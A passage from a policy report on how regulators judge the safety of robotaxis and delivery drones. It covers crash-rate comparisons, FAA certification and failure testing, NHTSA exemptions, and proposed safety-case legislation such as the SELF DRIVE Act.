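IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because it had no mileage data for them. It identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies.

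Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used California mileage data to compare driverless services in San Francisco, where Waymo had reported about one million miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Cruise's crash rate was higher than Waymo's. A good record for Waymo is therefore weak evidence that another company's cars are safe, even at the same level of automation.

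Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi that entered service in September 2026, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that half of them happened in driverless service, at about five miles per hour or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. The total therefore includes crashes outside driverless service, and calculating a crash rate would require the matching mileage.

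Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argued in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company's crashes were rising faster than its mileage. The newsletter's main figure, 950 crashes with air bag deployments in nine months, is for Tesla's Level 2 system. It reflects the software and a supervising driver together, so it can't give a crash rate for the robotaxis.

Industry-wide estimates are weaker still. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles drove about 187 million miles in the US in 2025, and that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. It estimates the mileage by scaling up Waymo's total, assuming that Waymo's market share is midway between 49% and 68%. The narrower reporting rules of June 2025 may also explain part of the fall in incidents.

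One way to include every company without knowing its mileage is to compare the kinds of crashes its cars have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police reports. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. Waymo still accounts for most of the data, and a company's mix of crashes could look reassuring even if its cars crashed far too often.

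### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main crash studies. The first Swiss Re paper had six authors, three of whom had also worked on Waymo's crash-rate research. Waymo lets others download the mileage and crash identifiers behind its results. IIHS chose its own set of crashes and reached a similar conclusion, but it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions.

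Those descriptions may favor the companies that write them. Jang looked at 26 crashes in which the location of the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. From the companies' accounts, the language model identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only seven. The accounts also left out facts recorded elsewhere on the form, such as police involvement.

Using a standard like IIHS's, Jang found that 26.8% of the crashes seemed reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the same difference applied to Waymo's 64 crashes, the count would be about 79 and the reduction would be 61% instead of 68%. The bias is worth correcting but too small to reverse the result.

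The benchmark of an average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating this benchmark is not enough. Teoh attributed part of Waymo's advantage to the absence of drunk driving, distraction and, as far as he knew, speeding, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

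Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring the effect on today's roads. It uses an alert, sober driver as a standard in simulations, but the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are reasonable, but the average driver is a poor guide to how safe a regulator should eventually require robotaxis to be.

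**Unreported crashes.** Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rate for air bag crashes, and it finds an 82% reduction there too. The true rate of unreported crashes may vary between cities, but the correction would have to be far off to explain the whole difference between Waymo's injury rate and that of human drivers.

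A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that the robotaxi was unoccupied in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied robotaxis were counted, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

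That is a substantial correction, but it applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to how often crashes happen. Waymo points out that its air bags open even when the car is empty. Air bag crashes are therefore the better measure here, and they fell just as much as injury crashes.

Waymo adjusts its human-driver benchmark to match where its cars drive. The benchmark covers only the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because dense areas have more crashes. The human injury rate in the benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

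The adjustment does not cover time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results are sound for those streets, but they may not hold on a freeway or in a Minnesota winter. Insurers face the same problem when a fleet moves, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines how they might price the fleet's liability in new conditions.

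Some comparisons make robotaxis look worse than they are because they set a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles per mile against the national rate of crashes per mile. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Fleet statistics use the second measure. In 2022 the national figures were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure overstates its relative risk by about three-quarters. For the same reason, 272 million miles is a somewhat strict requirement for a fleet that counts every fatal crash it is involved in.

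### Whether a record survives a software update

All these calculations assume that the risk per mile stays constant, but a software update can change it suddenly. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them up would leave too little data for each version, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Studies of automatic emergency braking similarly combine systems from several manufacturers. These are good reasons to use the average to measure past performance, but they do not show that the newest version is as safe as the ones before it.

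The time needed to show that a new version is safer than human drivers depends on which outcome is measured. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four longest-served cities. At that rate, if the count restarted with each update, the fleet would need about four weeks without a serious injury crash to show that it was safer on that measure, and about a year and a half without a death to show the same for deaths.

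It is harder to detect that a new version is worse than the old one. Waymo currently has about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, which works out to nine or ten every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the company would probably notice within a month or two. Serious injury crashes happen only about once every 90 million miles, so if an update doubled those and left minor crashes unchanged, the increase might not be clear from the crash record for years.

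Vehicles in a fleet share software, so their crashes are not fully independent. An error triggered by an unusual road layout could cause several crashes in a day when statistics that assume independent crashes would predict none. Outsiders are even less likely to spot a bad update, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the software version in a crash report confidential.

A researcher in the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggested that it is more realistic to judge mileage by how much it adds to the confidence engineers already have from design work and testing, since every company starts with some evidence.

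For example, suppose they believe there is a 90% chance that a new version has a tenth of the human death rate, and a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. The chance that it is the dangerous version falls only to about 8% after 10 million miles without a death, and to about 1.4% after 100 million. This takes far fewer miles than starting without prior evidence, but the conclusion depends on the original 90%, which has to come from evidence other than driving. The miles count in full only if the software and the conditions stay the same.

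### Flight hours, deliveries and accidents

The same formula works for drones, with flights or flight hours in place of miles. A company that had made 100,000 ten-minute deliveries without a serious accident could be 95% confident that its true rate was below 3 per 100,000 flights. The same record would show only that the rate was below 18 per 100,000 flight hours. To show a rate below one per 100,000 hours, the company would need 300,000 hours without a serious accident, or 1.8 million deliveries. A single accident would raise the number of deliveries needed to about 2.8 million.

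Whether to measure drone safety per flight or per hour depends on the danger. Flights are the better denominator for dangers that arise once per trip, such as takeoff, landing and lowering a package, while hours are better for parts that wear out, such as motors. To find out whether drones are safer than delivery vans, a researcher would need injuries per delivery for both, including injuries to people on the ground.

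The accident count can also mislead, because the definition the National Transportation Safety Board described in 2021 excludes cases in which a small drone is destroyed but no one is seriously injured. Part 107 does not require remote pilots to report their flight hours, so the FAA cannot turn their accident reports into a rate.

Small programs leave wide uncertainty about safety even when they keep good records. In August 2026 the FAA announced a second phase of BEYOND, its program for advancing drone flights beyond the operator's sight, with up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 To Expand Drone Integration* (2026). If participants fly different drones over different terrain, pooling their hours gives a larger total but weaker evidence about any one design. A clean record over farmland is poor evidence of safety over a city, where a falling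 drone is more likely to hit somebody.

Collisions with crewed aircraft are the hardest risk to measure, because they should be extremely rare and a single one could kill everyone on board. A program with 10,000 collision-free hours could rule out only rates above 30 per 100,000 hours, which is far higher than any regulator would accept. Flight records on that scale cannot settle the dispute over whether Part 108 should require drones to detect every aircraft near them.

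## Stated operating limits, manufacturer declarations and safety cases

Crash and flight records take years to build up, and they are of little use for judging a system in conditions where it hasn't operated. A regulator can also ask the maker to state in writing what the system can do and where not to use it. The FAA requires this for some drones. NHTSA does not require it for ordinary self-driving cars, but it attaches written conditions when it exempts a car from the equipment standards. Two bills in Congress would require manufacturers of self-driving cars and trucks to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

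### Drones that fly over people

For most flights under Part 107, a drone's maker does not have to declare anything about how safely the drone flies, only that it broadcasts its identity and location. Stricter rules apply when the drone flies over people who are not taking part in the operation. Since 2021, Part 107 has divided drones into four categories for this purpose:

- **Category 1:** The drone weighs no more than 0.55 pounds with everything on board and has no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. The maker files no declaration about injuries.
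- **Category 2:** A falling drone must injure a person less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, which is what a one-pound weight has after falling 11 feet. The maker must file a declaration.
- **Category 3:** The limit is 25 foot-pounds, and the maker must again file a declaration. The drone may not fly over open-air crowds, and elsewhere it may fly over people only in passing or at restricted sites where everyone knows about the flight.
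- **Category 4:** The drone has an FAA airworthiness certificate, and the pilot must follow its approved operating limits.

For Categories 2 and 3, the maker tests the drone with a method that the FAA has accepted (a "means of compliance"). The maker then sends the agency a declaration of compliance. In it, the maker identifies the model and the method, and affirms that the drone stays within the injury limit, cannot cut skin and has no safety defects. Pilots may use the drone in that category only after the FAA accepts the declaration. The agency does not routinely repeat the tests, but the maker must let officials inspect its factory and technical data and watch tests. The FAA can rescind a declaration if the drone is found not to comply.

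The maker must also supply operating instructions that describe the system and its limitations, list the modifications an owner can make without taking the drone out of its category, and explain how to check and change its settings. The injury limit concerns how badly a falling drone would hurt someone, but Part 107 sets no numerical limit on how often a drone may fall.

The FAA has more control over drones that need a type certificate. One is Matternet's M2, a delivery drone that in 2022 became the first to receive a certificate under the agency's current approach. The maker has to write a flight manual with operating limits, procedures, performance figures and loading information, and the FAA must approve the part that contains the limits. A company that wants to fly in stronger winds than the manual allows has to ask the FAA first.

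Part 108, which the FAA has proposed but not finalized, would rely on manufacturers' declarations for drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Standards bodies such as ASTM International would write the detailed technical requirements, the FAA would decide whether to accept them, and the manufacturer would declare that its drone complied. Industry committees can revise a standard faster than the FAA can revise a regulation. But manufacturers sit on those committees, so the public would depend on the FAA to have enough engineers to recognize a weak standard and to reject it.

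### What became of voluntary self-assessments

NHTSA first asked self-driving car companies for written safety information in 2016, in a letter covering 15 subjects. In September 2017 it replaced the letter with a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment covering 12 subjects, including the operational design domain, the fallback, cybersecurity and how the company tested the system. The new guidance dropped privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. The assessments did not need NHTSA's approval, and companies could test or deploy a vehicle without waiting for a response.

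Waymo published the first assessment in October 2017, other developers followed, and NHTSA kept an index of them on its website. The documents gave outsiders a readable account of each company's approach, but a company could describe its testing program at length without reporting any results or saying what result would have stopped the launch. Companies also faced no penalty for letting an assessment go out of date.

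The assessments never became mandatory. When NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption in July 2026, it said it was updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will cover emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash. Companies can use it to learn what the agency expects, but they will not be required to follow it.

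### The conditions on Zoox's exemption

NHTSA can impose binding limits when a vehicle needs an exemption. It first allowed Zoox to run a demonstration only in the areas and on the routes listed with its application, and Zoox could not sell the vehicles or charge fares. The company had to apply again to run a commercial service. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for public comment on that application and on what conditions to attach, according to a Federal Register notice.

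The commercial exemption that NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. It covers parts of eight equipment standards, including those for mirrors, wipers, lamps, brakes and window glass. The agency found that requiring Zoox to comply would keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

None of the eight standards covers driving skill, but the conditions do. Zoox may operate only under "Operational Authorizations," which NHTSA can update and expand as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains that a manufacturer can start service under an initial authorization and request changes later. Zoox therefore needs NHTSA's agreement before it goes beyond its authorization, unlike the operator of an ordinary robotaxi.

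Zoox must also report more than other companies do, including inappropriate stops on the road, according to Carrier Management (2026). The Standing General Order doesn't require a company to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it, but Zoox would probably have to report the stop. Zoox's remote operators must all be in the United States, the company may not sell the vehicles to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

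Attaching conditions to exemptions is the closest NHTSA comes to supervising how a robotaxi drives before something goes wrong. The agency is rewriting the equipment standards for vehicles without human drivers, and it expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. If so, NHTSA would lose its means of imposing those conditions unless a new rule or statute replaced them.

### How a safety case works

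A safety case consists of a claim about what is safe and under what conditions, an argument for why the claim is true, and evidence for each step of the argument. An engineer who disagrees can then point to the step that fails.

Suppose a developer wants to run robotaxis on residential streets with a 25 mph limit, where a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van. The developer claims that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk to that pedestrian. It argues that the cars slow to 15 mph when a van blocks their view, so they can usually stop in time.

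The distance a car needs to stop is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road (a deceleration of 23 ft/s²), a car needs about 22 feet to stop from 15 mph and 48 feet from 25 mph. If a pedestrian appears 30 feet ahead, a car traveling at 15 mph stops with about eight feet to spare, while one traveling at 25 mph is still moving at about 19 mph when it reaches the pedestrian.

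| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes a blocked view and slows to 15 mph | logs of drives past parked vans | a hedge or dumpster blocks the view instead |
| It starts braking within half a second | track tests with adult and child dummies | only a child's head is visible |
| It brakes as hard as the calculation assumes | brake tests on several surfaces | rain, ice or worn tires |
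| People rarely step out less than 22 feet ahead | street observations and simulation | children are leaving a school |

If rain reduced the braking to 13 feet per second every second, the car would need almost the full 30 feet. If someone stepped out only 20 feet ahead on a dry road, the car would hit them at about 6 mph. The developer therefore can't claim that its cars will never hit a pedestrian. It has to say how often such collisions would happen, how bad the injuries would be and what level of risk it considers acceptable. That level, called the acceptance criterion, is partly a value judgment, and the company has an interest in where it is set.

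### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Under U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a manufacturer could not sell or deploy an automated driving system without first developing a safety case. The document would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would include:

- the hardware and software, including sensors, brakes, steering and backup components
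- the full operational design domain and how the system drives within it
- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods the company used
- an analysis of the system's safety performance, with the company's acceptance criteria
- how the system anticipates and responds to potential crashes
- any signals that warn other road users when the vehicle is stopping in a minimal risk condition
- how the vehicle meets a list of required competencies

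The competencies include recognizing the edge of the operational design domain, responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and obeying traffic law. A Level 3 system would have to give its user enough time to take over safely, and a Level 4 or 5 system would have to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary. The list also includes a cybersecurity plan. The introduced text mistakenly refers to paragraph 5 for the competencies, which are in paragraph 4.

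The bill would keep self-certification. NHTSA could require the manufacturer to certify that it had completed a safety case, and could ask to see it, but would not have to read or approve it before the vehicle went on sale. Violations could bring civil penalties.

The bill would require the Department of Transportation to issue a final rule by September 30, 2027, requiring a safety case for each version of a driving system. If the department missed the deadline, it would have to explain the delay to two committees of Congress. Requiring a safety case for each version could help because a fleet's past mileage may not apply to its newest software. But the bill does not define "version." Companies would spend much of their time revising paperwork if every small update counted, while a risky update could go out under an old safety case if only major releases did.

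The bill would also create a national repository for crash and mileage data. Once its rules took effect, the Standing General Order would no longer apply to vehicles with automated driving systems.

| Subject | Standing General Order | Proposed repository |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious crash | five days after notice | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice, whichever is later |
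| Crash with only property damage and no tow | monthly report in most cases | no report |
| Mileage | no report | quarterly for five years |
| State access | public files | access to crash reports, with confidentiality rules |

The mileage reports would cover companies that now publish nothing, but they would be less useful than the figures Waymo releases. The bill would require companies to report their total miles and their miles in paid service, but not miles by city or type of road, so nobody could use the reports alone to compare a fleet with human drivers on the same streets. Companies could also claim that some of the data is confidential.

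NHTSA would no longer receive reports of minor collisions. It would still not automatically receive a report when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, even if the company had claimed in its safety case that the system responds correctly to school buses.

Under the bill, a state could no longer prohibit the sale or deployment of a driving system if its manufacturer "develops a safety case," and could no longer require crash reports of its own. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion, and injured people could still sue. The bill does not mention operating permits like California's, so a court might have to decide whether refusing one counts as prohibiting deployment. States would lose the power to prohibit a system once its manufacturer finished the safety case, whether or not a federal agency had found its argument sound.

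### What the truck provisions would add

Self-driving trucks have a separate bill because a different committee and a different agency oversee trucking. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles truck operations, which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates, while the Energy and Commerce Committee handles the vehicle standards that NHTSA writes. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee put its provisions into the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill.

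The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a performance-based safety standard for self-driving trucks and buses. The manufacturer would have to show, through a safety case, that the vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. This test is more definite than "unreasonable risk," but harder to pass honestly before a truck has driven many miles. The department would also have to decide which human drivers to use as the benchmark.

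The bill has more to say about people than the SELF DRIVE Act does. It would require:

- a person on board when the vehicle carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly children
- a driver in the driver's seat of any Level 3 truck
- qualified and licensed remote drivers, located in the United States, whose monitoring time counts toward the legal limits on driving hours

A committee of labor, industry, police, insurers, safety advocates and researchers would recommend further rules, including how many trucks one remote worker may be responsible for. The bill would also turn the current Standing General Order's requirements for reporting automated-vehicle incidents into formal rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would end the order for the same vehicles, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it passed both.

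### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill is law. A subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to send the SELF DRIVE Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, incorrectly attributes this vote to the full committee. The full committee later approved a separate vehicle bill without major provisions on self-driving cars, and had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act by June. The SELF DRIVE Act's deadline for the repository rule, September 30, 2026, has passed.

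BUILD America 250 had much broader support. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22, but this too was a committee vote, although the title of Peters and colleagues' article suggests otherwise. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reports that the full House had neither debated nor voted on it by early November. Congress instead extended the existing transportation law until December 11, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026).

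Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will expire, and Democrats will then take control of the House. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the likely chair of the transportation committee, has said he will not start from scratch on the transportation bill. The truck provisions therefore have a reasonable chance of returning in some form. The SELF DRIVE Act's chances are worse because its subcommittee vote split on party lines (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*) and the party that supported it is losing its majority.

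### Approval before sale under UN rules

Many countries outside the United States follow vehicle regulations written under a 1958 United Nations agreement. A national authority approves a type of vehicle or system before sale, and other member countries recognize the approval. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, applies this method to Level 3 lane-keeping systems. The manufacturer gives the authority documents describing the system, its operating limits and its safety concept, and the authority checks them and has the system tested.

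Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT through this process in December 2021. In the United States, only states with permit systems, such as California, reviewed it before sale.

In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft calls for a safety case and a safety management system, and the authority would audit both. Member countries have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before 2027. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement and would not have to adopt its approval system. The SELF DRIVE Act would require American companies to produce a document broadly similar to the safety case, but without the outside audit.

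### Whether a self-certified safety case informs the regulator

Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act argue that it is needed because there is no federal standard for driving. Bob Latta, the bill's sponsor, presents it as a way to fill that gap, and an industry group that represents Waymo and carmakers has pushed for it over resistance from unions, according to Bloomberg Government. A safety case is useful when there is no agreed driving test, because companies can make different arguments for different designs. It also creates a record. If a robotaxi going 19 mph hit someone behind a van, NHTSA could ask for the safety case and check whether the company had promised that the car would slow down, and on what evidence.

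Writing the document can also improve the vehicle, because an engineer who has to explain why the car will stop in time may discover that nobody has tested it in the rain.

Critics object to how much the bill would give companies in return. Before the bill was formally introduced, Brooks (2026) testified on the proposal for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, and called its assertion of federal authority "broad and unnecessary." Wilson reports a related complaint from safety groups that BUILD America 250 would allow the rapid rollout of "untested" vehicles. "Untested" is an overstatement, since a manufacturer could hardly write a credible safety case without tests. But under the SELF DRIVE Act, the manufacturer would choose many of the tests, interpret the results and set the acceptance criteria.

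People who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though contractors and officials had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway." The Nimrod team also had outside advisers, so an independent reviewer is not enough if the reviewer shares the company's assumptions.

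Federal vehicle standards must use objective terms, and the SELF DRIVE Act would let NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for safety cases. An official can easily check whether a document contains a hazard analysis, but deciding whether the analysis is sound takes judgment. NHTSA could therefore find it easier to penalize a company for omitting a section than for making a bad argument.

The critics have the stronger argument about the bill as written. A regulator can learn a great deal from a safety case, but only if someone with enough expertise looks for its flaws, and the bill does not require anyone outside the company to do that before the vehicle carries passengers. NHTSA's January 2025 proposal for a voluntary oversight program would have asked companies for an independent assessment, and Congress could require one too without creating a full approval system. Congress could also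 make the limits on state authority depend on that assessment, so that a company could not displace a state's review just by completing its own safety case.

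## Tests of defined failures

A company that writes its own safety case may leave out failures it hasn't thought of. A regulator can reduce that risk by naming failures and requiring the company to show what its machine does when they happen. The FAA does this for drones that need a type certificate. NHTSA does it for brakes and some other parts of a car, but not for the automated driving system.

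### How the FAA tests a drone before certifying it

To certify an airliner, the FAA relies heavily on engineering analysis of each system. For small drones, it relies more on flying the finished aircraft and deliberately causing failures. It issues a set of requirements for each model, called durability and reliability criteria, and the wording is mostly the same across models. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) proposed a set for Matternet's M2, and the FAA later issued the final version. By the time the M2 was certified in 2022, Matternet and UPS had been making paid deliveries in the United States for three years under other FAA permissions.

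The maker first describes the intended operation, including the weather, the airspace, the ground equipment and how many drones one pilot will control. The limits of that operation determine what the maker has to test. For example, a maker that wants approval to fly in 25 mph winds has to test the drone in them. The FAA had first planned to base the testing on how many people lived below the drone's routes, but it changed the basis after public comments, according to its final criteria for another drone, the TELEGRID DE2020 (FAA, 2022).

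The maker must also list the parts whose failure could end a flight or make the drone uncontrollable, and set maintenance schedules or replacement dates for them. It must test all software that could affect safety, track changes and record defects. The drone must fly at 5% above its maximum weight without losing control, and its structure must survive the repeated loads of its planned service life.

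The maker then runs durability flights across the full range of approved conditions, including the worst combinations, such as a full load on a hot, windy day. No failure may cause a crash, a loss of control, a flight outside the approved area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Once an aircraft enters the program, the maker must report all its flights, so it can't leave out bad ones. The tests must not depend on an exceptionally skilled or alert pilot.

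The FAA leaves the number of hours the drone must fly, along with other details, to the means of compliance it accepts for the project, not the published criteria. When the Air Line Pilots Association asked for more specific protections in the criteria for Wing's Hummingbird drone, the FAA replied that the means of compliance would address how to assess failures and how much protection the equipment needed.

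Leaving out the number lets the FAA require more of a drone that will fly over a city than of one that will fly over farmland, but it makes the published criteria hard for an outsider to judge. By the zero-failure formula, 300 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below one per 100 hours. A test of that length can catch an unreliable design but can't show that serious failures are rare.

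### Failures the maker has to cause

The most direct requirement is in the FAA (2022) criteria for the Flirtey F4.5, another delivery drone. The maker must show by test that a "probable failure" will not cause a loss of control or let the drone leave its approved area. FAA guidance for crewed aircraft defines a probable failure as one that engineers expect to occur at least once during the life of each aircraft.

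The criteria name the equipment to cover. The examples below are illustrations, since the exact tests depend on the design.

| Equipment | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Propulsion | stop one motor during a climb with a full load |
| Command link | cut the signal at the far end of a route |
| GPS | remove the position signal while the drone flies near buildings |
| Flight controls without a backup | freeze a sensor during a turn |
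| Control station | shut down the pilot's computer in mid-flight |

Each test must take place at the most critical point of the flight, with the largest number of drones per pilot that the maker wants approved. The number of drones matters because one broken ground station can affect every drone it controls, and a pilot who can handle one drone in trouble might not be able to handle ten.

A drone can pass without finishing its delivery, for example if it loses a motor but descends under control into a field inside the approved area. The criteria list failures one at a time and do not expressly require tests of every combination. A drone that can handle losing either GPS or the command link may still fail if a radio jammer blocks both at once.

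The maker must then demonstrate certain capabilities. The FAA's proposed list for the M2 included regaining control after a lost link, supplying enough electricity to every system, and letting the pilot safely discontinue the flight. The pilot must also be able to change the route and abandon a takeoff or landing.

Other capabilities need a test only if the maker asks for approval to use them. These include geofencing (software that keeps the drone inside a boundary) and detecting and avoiding other aircraft. A type certificate alone therefore doesn't show that a drone can avoid another aircraft, such as a crop duster.

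### A lost link, from signal loss to landing

A lost link is the loss of the radio or data connection between a drone and the people controlling it. The FAA requires both an advance plan and a test for this failure. Under its criteria, the maker can choose to have the drone continue on a set route, circle, land or end the flight in some other safe way. The drone must begin the chosen action automatically and immediately, and the flight manual must describe it.

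Suppose a drone is about to carry blood samples between two hospitals. Its software checks the connection before takeoff. The flight manual states the minimum link quality the pilot needs to keep active control, and the drone may not take off if the link is below that minimum. The manufacturer can design the drone to block the takeoff or prohibit it in the manual.

Halfway through its flight, the drone passes behind a tall building and loses its signal. Radio links often drop out briefly, so the maker has to decide how long the signal must be missing before the drone treats the link as lost. If the limit is three seconds, the drone travels another 132 feet before it reacts. A shorter limit would make it abandon flights over harmless interruptions, while a longer one would leave it flying without supervision.

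After three seconds, the drone follows its plan and circles for two minutes in case the signal returns. An alarm sounds at the control station. The pilot can't send commands but knows from the flight manual where the drone will go, and can warn other crews or air traffic control if necessary.

If the signal returns, the pilot takes control again and decides whether to continue. The maker has to test this step too, because a drone that receives an old command or two conflicting ones when it reconnects could do something dangerous.

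If the signal does not return, the drone flies three minutes to a backup landing site a mile and a half away and takes another minute to descend. Including the wait for the signal, the whole plan takes six minutes. With only five minutes of battery left, the drone would have to skip the wait. The maker therefore has to plan for the battery and the link together, even though the criteria list them separately.

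The drone lands at the backup site, inside the recovery area, and staff collect the samples. This landing would not count as a failure during the durability flights, but a landing in the street outside the recovery area would.

The plan works only if the backup site is clear and no other aircraft is in the way. The drone can't get confirmation of either from anyone on the ground.

### How hard a falling drone may hit someone

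Type certification reduces how often a drone falls. The injury limits for flights over people (11 foot-pounds for Category 2 drones and 25 for Category 3) cover the harm a drone can do if it fails and hits somebody.

A moving object carries kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Eleven foot-pounds is 14.9 joules. For a drone weighing 1.5 pounds, or 0.68 kilograms:

v = √(2E/m) = √(2 × 14.9 / 0.68) ≈ 6.6 meters per second

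That is about 15 mph, the speed the drone would reach after falling just over seven feet. It would carry 25 foot-pounds at about 22 mph, after falling nearly 17 feet. Since drones usually fly much higher, a rule that limited the energy they *carry* would exclude almost every drone of this weight unless it had a parachute.

The FAA instead bases its limits on the energy that an object *transfers* on impact. A plastic drone bends and breaks when it hits someone, and it may glance off and keep moving, so the person absorbs only part of its energy.

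Suppose the 1.5-pound drone falls at 40 mph, carrying about 80 foot-pounds of energy. It clips a person's shoulder and continues at 30 mph with about 45 foot-pounds, so it loses about 35 in the collision. If breaking its arms and propellers absorbs 26 of those, the person receives about nine. The same drone could transfer far more if its heavy battery struck the top of someone's head. The maker therefore needs a method for finding the worst likely way the drone could hit a person, which cannot be calculated from weight and speed alone.

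In 2017, ASSURE, the FAA's university research program, found through crash-dummy tests that a small plastic drone posed much less danger to the head than a block of wood or steel of similar weight falling at a similar speed. The result depends on the drone's design, and one with a stiff metal frame would behave more like the block.

### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's 2025 proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, would replace the type certificate for drones flown under Part 108 with an "airworthiness acceptance" based on the maker's declaration of compliance. The drones would have to be made in the United States or in a country that has an airworthiness agreement with it.

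The Part 108 proposal covers many of the same subjects as the durability and reliability criteria, including lost links, equipment failures and flight tests, but the FAA would examine each model less closely. For a type certificate, FAA engineers work through the test plan and results with the maker. Under Part 108, an industry standard would supply most of the detail, and every maker could read it before designing a drone.

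This would help small companies, which now have to negotiate their tests without knowing what the FAA accepted from a competitor. But any mistake in the standard would affect every maker that used it. If the standard required a motor-failure test in a hover but not in a fast descent, every maker could declare compliance without testing the descent, which is more dangerous.

The proposal also assumes simplified controls. A person would tell the drone to land or return, and the automation would fly it. This would prevent many piloting errors, but the person could not fly the drone by hand if the automation malfunctioned. Safety would therefore have to depend more on tests of the automation than it does under Part 107. The FAA could still change any of these provisions in the final rule.

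### What the federal car standards test

NHTSA has required tests of defined failures for decades, but only for equipment. Its brake standard for light vehicles requires a car to stop from 62 mph within 230 feet, and within about 551 feet after one of its hydraulic circuits has failed. A manufacturer can run both tests with instruments on a measured track, and the results leave little room for dispute.

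These brake tests don't show whether a driving system brakes at the right time. A robotaxi could pass all of them and still hit a pedestrian because its software misclassified the person as a shadow.

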